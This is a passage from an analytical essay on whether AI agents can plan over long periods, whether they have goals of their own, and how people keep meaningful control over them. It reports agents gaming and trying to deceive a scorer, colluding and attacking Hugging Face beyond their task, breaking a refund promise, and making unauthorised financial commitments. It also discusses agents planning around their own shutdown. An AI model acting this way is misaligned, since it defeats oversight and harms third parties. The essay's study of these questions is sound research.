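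A simulation leaves out customers who test the agent for fun. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People did the physical work, while the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a chat service. The shop lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

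The agent gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts. The reasoning behind the plan was sound, but within days the agent was offering discounts again. Bratman's account requires a plan to settle a matter until there is a reason to reopen it, but here a customer's request was enough for the agent to drop its plan. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second trial, with newer models and better tools, had largely eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money.

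### Drifting from the goal

The agent in Anthropic's office was still trying to run a shop when it brought back the discounts, but an agent can also gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given, which researchers call *goal drift*. If the founder asks for profit and the agent spends the autumn trying to please customers even at the expense of profit, its goal has drifted. But if it asks her whether growth should now come first and she agrees, she has changed the goal herself.

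In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift from their assigned goals. They gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then exposed them to pressure towards a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test, but all of the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. This suggests that an agent that has spent a long time on one subgoal may keep pursuing it after it stops being useful.

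A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, but less than a hundredth of what a single run of Vending-Bench uses. The founder also needs more than an agent that can hold a goal through one long record, because an agent in a long-running business must pass its goal on through summaries and notes, each of which could change it slightly.

### Promises about later

Planners also have to keep the commitments they make. If Bratman arranges to see a friend on Sunday, he can usually count on remembering that day. A language model can't keep a promise to do something tomorrow unless other software starts it again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. A chatbot with no scheduler makes an empty promise when it offers to remind someone tomorrow to pay the rent.

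Tang and colleagues gave language models 293 requests, such as "Tell me when the CI run on my PR finishes", where the CI run is an automatic software test. One set-up gave the model no tools, and another gave it only basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. Three more each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling a later action, storing a memory, or passing a request to human staff.

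Without tools, four small models gave bad answers 45.9% of the time, making an empty promise in 37.2% of their answers and claiming to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%. The grader was too strict, but even after correcting for its false alarms, at least 31.5% of the answers were bad. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol gave bad answers only 4.4% of the time and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. That result deserves some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the grader.

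A scheduler reduced the small models' failures to 14.8%. In 7.6% of the promises that required the scheduler, the model never used it. A person can make a commitment just by deciding to, but an agent of this kind also has to use the scheduler when it makes the promise.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- They told the models plainly what they could and couldn't do after the conversation. Bad answers fell to 25% when the models had no tools, but didn't fall when they had a scheduler.
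- They instructed the models never to promise anything they hadn't scheduled. This worked better, but the models then refused more requests that they could have met.
- They checked each answer and made the model rewrite the bad ones. This removed the most failures without tools and led to fewer needless refusals than the strict instructions did. It made the answers honest, but it didn't get any more reminders set.

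If the founder's agent tells a customer that the shop will send a refund on Friday, the founder should therefore check that something will start the agent that day and direct it to the refund. A line in the agent's notes won't help if nothing prompts the agent to read it.

Acting on an intention at the right time is a separate ability, which psychologists call *prospective memory* in people. Tang and colleagues mention two tests of it from 2026, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which both assume the agent is still running at the right time. They also cite evidence that language models fail to act on delayed intentions and break public promises when doing so is to their advantage.

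An example of the last problem comes from Vending-Bench 2, where Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The agent promised a customer a refund for an out-of-date snack, then kept the money because every dollar counted. It was still pursuing its goal, but a shopkeeper who plans well has to fit the pursuit of profit around the promises she has made, and the agent failed to do this.

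### A year in real time

None of these tests follows an agent pursuing one goal for a calendar year, and a simulated year passes far faster than a real one. In a real year, a supplier might go bankrupt, the law might change, or the founder might stop answering messages for a month.

The agent would probably change too. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. If the company that supplies the founder's agent switches to a new model in May, that model will take over a plan it didn't make, with only the notes the old one left. It might follow the plan too rigidly because the notes leave out the reasons for it, or drop it at the first difficulty. Researchers could test this in a simulation by replacing the model halfway through. A test in real time would take a year, and its models would be out of date by the end.

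Comparisons with people are also scarce. The person who tried Vending-Bench played a single game, and the professionals who did METR's tasks worked for hours or days, with pay and clear instructions. A fair comparison would have several people run the same shop for a year and count how many lost interest partway through.

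## Whether an agent that plans well has goals of its own

To run the shop for a year, the founder's agent would have to keep trying to make a profit after every setback. It would look for another supplier if the current one raised its prices, and get a new password if the payment service rejected the old one. Some people who study the risks of AI think that any system that reliably does this already has a goal in the sense that matters. Others think the goal can still be only the founder's, however well the agent plans. This matters to her because an agent with goals of its own might not stop when she asks it to.

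### Steering past obstacles

The argument that good planners must have goals starts from the unpredictability of long tasks. Nobody can list a year's problems in advance, so an agent can't succeed by preparing a response to each one. It has to notice obstacles and find ways around them while still pursuing the same outcome, because an agent that changed its goal at every obstacle would rarely achieve what it set out to do. Anything that succeeds at long tasks in an unpredictable world will therefore behave as if it wants something.

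Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings about much the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition is purely behavioural and leaves aside what goes on inside the system, including whether language models have intentions. Wanting in this sense is a matter of degree. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but shows no sign of wanting anything outside the game.

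People who accept this argument aren't reassured when today's models seem to want very little, because they expect models to want more as they get better at long tasks. When the agent in Anthropic's office shop brought back its discounts because customers asked for them, its planning was bad and its wants were weak, which they consider the same failing.

The second step of the argument is that the outcome may not be the one the makers intended. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and people evolved a taste for good meals and admiring friends, which used to go along with having descendants. Contraception later weakened that link, but people still enjoyed both. Similarly, a company that rewards shop agents for reported profits may end up with agents that steer towards profits, good reports, or some mixture of things that happened to earn rewards. This step is weaker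 than the first because it relies on an analogy. A company can test its agents and retrain them if it dislikes what it finds, whereas natural selection had no intended result to check against.

Finally, suppose the founder decides in June to close the shop. An agent that is still aiming for a profit in December might treat her decision as one more obstacle.

A car's navigation system is only an apparent counterexample to this last step. It finds a new route after every wrong turn, yet the driver can change the destination with a tap. It can't plan around the tap because nothing in its calculations represents the driver. The founder's agent, by contrast, reads her email and could predict in May that she was thinking of closing. If it can plan around a supplier's decisions, it can in principle plan around hers. Whether it would do so depends on what it aims at. An agent that aims at a profit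 in December has a reason to interfere with her decision, while one that aims at whatever she currently wants does not.

### Separating the plan from the goal

The opposing argument is that the parts of an agent can exist separately. An agent needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, an ability to plan and a means of acting. A person has all four, but they are often divided between people. A management consultant can plan for a company without sharing its aims. An executor carries out the wishes of somebody who has died. People deciding which windows to lock can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it.

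The founder could build her shop this way. She writes the goal in a document that only she can edit. One program collects sales figures and suppliers' prices. A language model reads the goal and the figures and proposes a plan for the week, and another program places the orders. The model would produce an equally good plan for closing the shop if she made that the goal.

When the supplier raises its prices, the model receives the new figures, reads the goal again and proposes a different supplier. The whole system has worked around an obstacle to profit, as the first argument requires, but none of its parts has any attachment to profit. The two arguments are compatible up to a point, since one is about how the whole system behaves and the other is about where the goal is. The founder needs to know whether changing the document changes what the system does.

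She could find out by replacing "make the shop profitable" with "close the shop and pay everyone we owe". If the goal exists only in the document, the agent should start cancelling orders and overcome obstacles to closing as resourcefully as it did obstacles to selling. If it keeps finding reasons to delay, something other than the document is influencing it. The experiments on goal drift suggest one ordinary explanation, the tendency of language models to continue whatever pattern fills the record so far.

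This separation may be hard to achieve with a very capable planner. Companies train planners by rewarding plans that work, and the training may also instil preferences that nobody intended. A developer could also deliberately build in a preference, such as favouring suppliers that pay the developer a commission. Milder biases are probably unavoidable and often harmless, like those of a friend who never advises breaking the law. Separation also adds overhead, because the parts have to pass information to one another.

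The agent the founder actually has is only partly separated. A single model reads the situation, makes the plan and chooses each action. She can change its written instructions, but she can't see or edit whatever its training left in the model.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Some subgoals are useful for nearly any final goal. If somebody switches an agent off in June, it can't make a shop profitable by December, plant a forest or finish a dictionary. More money would help with all three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that self-preservation, keeping its present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. This idea, called *instrumental convergence*, suggests that even an agent with a harmless final goal could become dangerous.

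In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that things like resources would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that a capable agent would pursue them. Another £10,000 would be useful to almost any shop, but it doesn't follow that the founder should borrow it, let alone steal it. Useful things have drawbacks and risks. To show that a capable agent would pursue resources, somebody has to show that acquiring them beats the alternatives for most of the goals an agent might have.

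Gallow tests this by imagining an agent that gets its desires by chance, with a random value for every possible outcome. He then works out which choices it tends to make. Between two options it has no bias, because each is better half the time. With three or more, a bias appears. The agent ranks its options by expected value. If single outcomes vary in value with a standard deviation of σ, and an option's outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the option's expected value varies with a standard deviation of

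σ × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

The value of an option with one certain outcome has standard deviation σ, the same as the value of a single outcome. For a fifty-fifty gamble, the standard deviation is about 0.71σ, because a good outcome and a bad one partly cancel out. Options whose values vary more are more often the best of a group, and also more often the worst. If an agent has two certain options and one fifty-fifty gamble, all leading to different outcomes whose values follow a normal curve, it will choose the gamble about 30% of the time and each certain option about 35%. This is a small bias towards leaving less to chance.

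Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. He finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

Other philosophers think the case is weaker still. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because the rules of means and ends cover only the goals an agent has at the time. If the founder's agent gives up on profit on Tuesday, then on Wednesday it isn't neglecting any goal it still has. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that these arguments need an account of what "promoting" a goal is, and argues that neither of two leading accounts supports the frightening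 conclusion. It isn't obvious what should count as promoting a goal. For example, renting a second storeroom might make a profit more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than spending the same money on advertising.

Real agents' goals aren't drawn at random, however. Gallow's result shows how much to expect from instrumental rationality alone, and a company's training could easily change what agents pursue. Agents trained on tasks that reward growth may learn to accumulate money, while agents penalised for taking more than they need may learn restraint.

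"More power" is also hard to define in general. Having £50,000 in the bank helps a shop buy a competitor, while having thousands of loyal customers helps it survive a scandal, so which gives it more power depends on what its owner is trying to do. This is less of a problem for an agent that might gain control of nearly everything, because it would then have both the money and the customers. The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore more reliable for an agent that could plausibly take over a country than for one that runs a shop.

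### How hard models pursue the goals they receive

If good planning and wanting go together, researchers should be able to measure the wanting. Counting successes isn't enough, because an agent that builds a poor tower of blocks may be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

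goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even modest ones, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. The model's score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

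Most of the eight models researchers tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model measured less when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built its towers without doing so. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when researchers told it to "really go for it", though still well below what its abilities allowed, and did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter.

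The models ranked in roughly the same order on goal-directedness from task to task. The order was mostly the same when a tower kept falling down and the models could either rebuild it or give up. So goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, distinct from its ability.

These results fit the claim that wanting and success at long tasks arrive together, since these models had little of either, but they are a weak test of it. A better test would measure the models of late 2026, which can finish far longer tasks. If those models still fell this far short of what they were able to do, the claim would be doubtful. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its instructions. A model whose training favoured short answers might have stopped measuring because it was pursuing brevity.

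A later experiment examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

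They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys usually matter in games. If so, training gave the model a target that competed with the one in its instructions, which is a small, harmless example of what the argument about wanting predicts. The effect was weak, though, and the model nearly always reached the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, as other researchers had done with the Othello board. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. An average of about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the model seems to have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map rather than neglecting the goal. However, the maps may be a by-product that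 the model doesn't use to choose its moves, because changing its activity in one layer at a time did not affect them.

### What models choose when asked to choose

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the model has to pick one. The study compares five models with 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. The game had six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose which potion to attempt and then guessed its recipe. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions. They had not been offered any reward for learning the recipes.

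People mostly learned the recipes anyway. They got 40% of their attempts right during the game and 64% on the test. Many tried the possible ingredients in order and later rehearsed the recipes in turn. GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned nearly every recipe, and which chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did. But people differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did.

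Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as the student participants, did little to change these conclusions. Even Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, chose differently from people.

Brewing the same potion 100 times is a good plan if a model takes the instructions to mean that it should succeed as often as possible, so the results don't necessarily show that people are curious and models aren't. The players who tried all six may have been pursuing a goal of their own, or they may have guessed that a researcher would want to see them learn. The study does show that anyone who lets a model choose goals shouldn't assume it will choose as people would. Molinaro and colleagues add that matching people isn't always desirable. They used models from 2025 and set GPT-5 to do as little reasoning as possible in the main comparison. Gemini's results suggest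 that the gap could narrow.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 176 people and GPT-4o a list of things in a living room and asked them to invent ways to pass the time with them. When the list included another person, 58% of the tasks that people invented involved more than one player, compared with fewer than 30% of GPT-4o's. People proposed pillow fights and guessing games, while GPT-4o more often suggested music and writing. About a third of people's tasks were relaxing or household activities, which GPT-4o hardly ever suggested.

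The people's choices also reflected their characters. Those who scored high on openness to change invented tasks that other people rated as more novel and more fun. GPT-4o didn't reproduce this pattern when given a particular person's questionnaire scores. Yet the raters found its tasks more novel and slightly more fun than the human ones. GPT-4o's tasks had little connection with anybody's life, which is perhaps unsurprising, since it has no free time to fill and no friends to spend it with. These findings also come from a single, old model.

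In both studies the model chose a goal because a researcher asked it to, so neither shows whether a model would set itself a goal without being asked.

### Who sets the goals in practice

Most agents don't have the chance to set their own goals, because something outside them starts each piece of work. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, lists the usual triggers as a user's request, an event, a command, a schedule or a result from a tool. Ferreira contrasts these agents with *proactive* ones, which would watch what was happening and decide whether to act at all. Such an agent might learn at 2 a.m. that the founder's supplier had gone bankrupt, and have to choose between waking her, ordering elsewhere and waiting until morning. It would be deciding when to act, but in pursuit of a goal she had set.

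Ferreira calls an agent *delegated* as long as somebody has authorised it to act for them and can withdraw the authorisation, and *autonomous* if nobody has, regardless of where its goal came from. By this test, the founder's agent would still be delegated if it came up with the idea of selling furniture. The test is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for the furniture, but it doesn't help to predict what the agent will do if she withdraws her permission.

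AI companies are delegating larger parts of their own research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and said that people still set its research priorities. By Anthropic's measure, which uses ratings from its own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and leading a project is different from deciding what the research is for.

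The difference may matter less as people hand over larger tasks. If the founder asks for a profitable lamp shop, the agent chooses the supplier. If she asks for a profitable shop, it also chooses what to sell, and if she asks it to make her financially secure, it may decide whether to have a shop at all. She sets the final goal each time, but she leaves more of the important choices to the agent as subgoals. An agent could therefore make most of the decisions people care about without having a final goal of its own.

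### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took up subgoals that nobody had given them. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks that required breaking into a piece of software and retrieving a hidden code as proof. Some of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and then wrote an outside account of what the agents did, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

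Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent given one could have reported that and stopped. Many instead looked for a way to get a passing score without doing the task. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. They soon worked out how to produce the codes, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face as part of that effort. METR thinks they were mainly looking for information about the scorer rather than for answers.

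This is close to what the argument about steering past obstacles predicts. The agents met an obstacle that nobody had planned for and kept going. Each new subgoal served an earlier one. To get a passing score, they needed to deceive the scorer, and to do that they needed to know how it worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task but joined it anyway. OpenAI itself described one of the models involved, which was unreleased, as "highly persistent".

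The agents also seem to have been steering towards something other than what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI wanted the score only as a way to find out whether the agents could break into the software. In the same way, the founder looks at the accounts to find out how the shop is doing, and an agent that falsified them would defeat her purpose.

But a goal of getting a high score for oneself doesn't explain why some agents risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the others. Many of these agents expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose or gain. They may have adopted the group's aim as their own, or they may simply have followed the requests in the messages, as agents usually follow instructions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that could be traced back to it.

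Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined the exchange of messages, and at least one that came across the attack judged it malicious and refused to take part. The incident therefore doesn't show that every capable agent behaves like this. The evidence is also incomplete, because the investigators didn't have all of the communications. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text.

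The incident can also be explained without assuming that the agents had lasting goals of their own. Each agent had a task, and nearly everything it did can be understood as an attempt to pass. An agent with a different task might have been just as persistent. This would comfort the founder only a little, because an agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal it would have dropped the next day.

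It is still unclear where the persistence came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If OpenAI's training rewarded agents for passing by any means, a company might be able to fix the problem by rewarding them differently. But the persistence may instead come with the ability to finish long tasks, in which case every company that wants capable agents will have to deal with it.

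## The view that human agency survives as direction and supervision

A restaurant owner's cooks have goals of their own, and some would rather be working elsewhere, but she still runs the restaurant. People have always acted through others whose wishes differ from theirs. So the shop may still be the founder's project even if her AI agent has goals of its own. On this view, people can hand over most of the planning and still keep their agency, as long as they decide what the work is for and can correct how it goes.

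### Acting through somebody else

The strongest case for this view starts from the idea that an action is a person's own if it happens because of her reasons. Suppose the founder decides to stop selling a lamp because it is badly made, and the agent removes it from the shop that evening. She has withdrawn the lamp, although she didn't edit the page, because the agent acted on her decision and the lamp would have stayed on sale if she had thought it well made. She also still plans in Bratman's sense, since she has committed to a partial plan and lets the agent fill in the details.

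Managers work this way all the time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites the management writer Peter Drucker, who describes a manager setting goals and limits before a complex task and assessing the result afterwards, without stepping in during the work.

However, Drucker's manager has help that the founder lacks. A new employee learns from colleagues which customers matter most and which rules people bend. His manager can ask whether he sees why something is important, and learn from his answer. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent doesn't learn the job this way, and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. The agent in Anthropic's office shop, for example, soon brought back the discounts it had agreed to end. The founder therefore has to write down much of what a manager can leave unsaid.

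The argument also gets weaker as the person's instructions get vaguer, because fewer of the AI agent's choices depend on her reasons. So on this view, her agency is a matter of degree.

### Sheridan's five functions

Engineers have long studied what people do once a machine takes over a job they used to do by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, call this supervisory control: people start, monitor and adjust processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which in the shop would look like this:

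1. **Plan.** The founder decides what the shop is for and roughly how it should make money.
2. **Teach.** She puts this into instructions and settings for the agent.
3. **Monitor.** She watches what the agent does.
4. **Intervene.** She stops or corrects it when something goes wrong.
5. **Learn.** She works out what to do differently next time.

*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares supervisory control to working through a talented assistant, and treats monitoring as the operator's main task. That suits someone who watches a few dials all day. The founder's agent might take 600 actions a day, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take her five hours, on top of her day job. Checking one in fifty would take six minutes, but those twelve actions would probably all look fine even if the overall pattern were bad.

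Baum and colleagues think that this problem has no good solution while the agent is working. If the founder approves every action, she loses the benefit of having an agent, but if she waits for a pattern to emerge, she sees it only after the harm. So her effort is more useful in planning and teaching before the work starts, and in learning after it ends. She still has to monitor and intervene sometimes, but she can decide in advance what should make the agent stop and call her.

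### When a system is under meaningful control

Philosophers have developed an account of "meaningful human control" on which even someone who spends most of the day elsewhere could be in control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, it was common in automated warfare to require only that a human operator be somewhere in the chain of decisions. Critics thought this too loose, because the operator might have very little time and incomplete information.

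*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a more demanding account with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

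Neither condition requires anybody to operate the system from moment to moment. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic control engineering, where control depends on how much and how well the controller causally operates the machine. By the newer standard, the founder can be in control of her shop while asleep, and an employee who sits all night with a finger on the stop button isn't in control if he can't tell when to press it.

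Tracking is difficult because some reasons are closer to an action than others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, developed this idea using cars that can drive themselves or let a person drive. Such a car may respond perfectly to near reasons, like a pedestrian in the road or a gap in the next lane, but fail to respond to a distant one, like the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

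In the shop, a near reason is that a customer has left a lamp in her basket and a reminder might bring her back. A distant reason is that the founder wants customers to trust the shop. The agent could have a good near reason for each reminder and still send the same woman eleven in a fortnight. The founder can test whether the agent is tracking the distant reason by asking what would change if she stopped caring about trust. If the agent would send exactly the same emails, it wasn't tracking that reason.

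Baum and colleagues give a similar example of a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It declines meetings only for good reasons, such as a full diary, and she wouldn't object to any single refusal. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students, although supervising them is one of the things she cares about most.

Researchers also disagree about whose reasons count. Suppose the founder wants to trick customers into paying for a subscription, and the agent does it flawlessly. The agent has tracked her wishes, but Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that meaningful control requires tracking reasons that really do count for or against an action, whatever the person in charge wants. But if such reasons count equally for everybody, a system that follows them isn't under any particular person's control.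 Baum and colleagues answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. As a shopkeeper, the founder owes her customers honest descriptions, a duty that a passer-by doesn't have. This connects the reasons to her, but it also means that an agent could refuse her order and still track the reasons she ought to have, so meaningful control doesn't require the agent to obey her every order.

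### An agenda set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should write down her distant reasons in a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. The agenda has four kinds of content, illustrated here with a short example for the shop.

| Content | What the founder writes |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Make a profit over the calendar year. Repeat customers matter more than one-off sales. |
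| Authorisation boundaries | Spend up to £500 on any one order. Never borrow money or pass on customers' details. |
| Considerations | Customers should be able to trust the shop. Tell them the truth and settle complaints generously. |
| Escalation triggers | Ask before changing a price by more than 10% in a day. Ask if customers return more than 5% of a week's orders, or if anyone reports an injury. |

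The considerations apply to cases that the rules don't settle. The escalation triggers bring the founder back into the work under conditions she chose earlier. She can start an agenda from the duties she already has as a seller, an employer or a tenant, so she doesn't have to invent everything.

An agenda works only if the model has been trained to respond to it and other software enforces whatever the model might ignore. If the founder needs the £500 limit to hold, she should set it at the bank as well. Baum and colleagues also set three requirements for the system as a whole. The founder must be able to express reasons in it as well as rigid rules (*articulability*), compare what the agent did with those reasons (*inspectability*), and change them without waiting months for the change to take effect (*modifiability*).

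The founder then regularly reads the record of the agent's work and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral because each round should improve her agenda.

### The £39.60 lantern

Suppose a storm cuts off the electricity across several counties for two weeks. The shop sells a battery lantern for £20, and orders rise sharply. The agent raises the price by 5% a day. Each rise makes sense in the short term, since stock is running low and people are still buying, and none reaches the 10% trigger. But after 14 rises the lantern costs £20 × 1.05^14, or £39.60, and customers are telling one another that the shop is profiteering.

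The founder discovers this at her monthly review. She had never thought about prices in an emergency, but when she sees the pattern she finds that she has a firm opinion. She makes three changes:

- The agent must ask before it sets any price more than 15% above the price 30 days earlier. In November it would have had to ask on the third day, before charging £23.15.
- It mustn't charge more because customers are in an emergency.
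- It may still pass on a supplier's price rise, even in an emergency.

High demand is usually a good reason to raise a price, but she now thinks it stops being one during a blackout. Baum and colleagues expect this to happen constantly, because a new fact can cancel an otherwise good reason. They therefore think no list of rules could be complete. The founder can at least test the new agenda on a simulated storm before she relies on it.

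Critics can object that the agenda failed exactly when the founder needed it. She can revise it afterwards, but that helps only with the next storm. The agent could also stop and ask whenever a situation seems new, but it may not recognise this one as new, because a 5% price rise is an ordinary decision for a shop. This matters less when the founder can undo the damage, as she can here by refunding the difference. The approach suits work that people can reverse and that recurs often enough for them to learn from it, but it offers much less protection against a single disastrous mistake.

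Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which such a system can fail. Any of them could have led to the £39.60 lantern.

| Failure | What would have happened | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The founder should have thought of emergencies and didn't. | The founder |
| Translation | She wrote that prices must stay fair, but the software turned this into a limit on daily changes. | The company that supplies the agent |
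| Compliance | Her instruction reached the agent intact, and it raised the price anyway. | The company |
| Inspection | The rises continued because nobody compared the record with the agenda. | The founder if she didn't look, the company if the record was unreadable |

Customers would see the same price in all four cases. Anyone trying to tell the cases apart would need both the agenda as the founder wrote it and a record of what the agent did, which is a practical reason to keep both.

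### Answering without being at fault

A fifth possibility is that nobody did anything wrong. Perhaps the founder's agenda was as good as any careful shopkeeper would have written, the software worked, and she inspected the record on time, yet people paid double for a lantern during a power cut. Many philosophers have worried that AI systems create a *responsibility gap*, in which harm occurs and nobody had enough control or foresight to be responsible for it.

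Baum and colleagues deny that there is a gap here, because people can owe an explanation without deserving blame. They call this *strict moral answerability*, by analogy with strict offences in law, where a person can be liable without having intended harm or been careless. A customer who paid £39.60 is entitled to ask the founder why. The founder might justify the price, explain why she couldn't have anticipated the problem, or show that the matter lay outside her responsibility or that the agent didn't cause the harm. If none of these is true, she can apologise. People may blame her only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

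The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected to answerability of this kind. He holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. The founder had no such opportunity, because she was at work while the price was rising. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against treating customers badly. Writing the agenda was such a precaution, so she had a chance then to respond to the reasons against harming them.

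This seems to make people answerable for their luck. Two founders could write the same agenda, and the storm might hit only one founder's customers. Baum and colleagues accept that their account redistributes luck rather than removing it. Both founders are answerable for whatever happens within their roles, but only one has to explain a £39.60 lantern. That is fairly easy to accept if she only has to give an explanation, but it would be harder if she also faced a fine.

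More than one party can be answerable for the same harm. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine an assistant that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company running the assistant, the user and even the airline could each have prevented it, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Baum and colleagues add that responsibility doesn't shrink when people share it. The founder and her supplier can both owe the customer a full answer, and the practical problem is whom the customer should ask first.

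### Who pays

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's work on acting together to suggest how American courts could divide legal liability. On Bratman's account, when two people carry out a plan together, their smaller plans fit together, each adjusts to what the other does, and both know this. People often treat AI agents as if they could share a plan in this full sense, though Yao doesn't claim that they can. A court can still ask at what point the agent departed from the plan that the user had authorised.

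Yao's main example comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means. In such arrangements between people, courts generally hold someone liable for the harm a worker causes if they control how the worker does the job, but not if they specify only the result and hire an independent contractor. Yao thinks Heyneman was in the position of someone who hires a contractor. The companies behind the agent may therefore be liable if they let it make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman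 might share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts.

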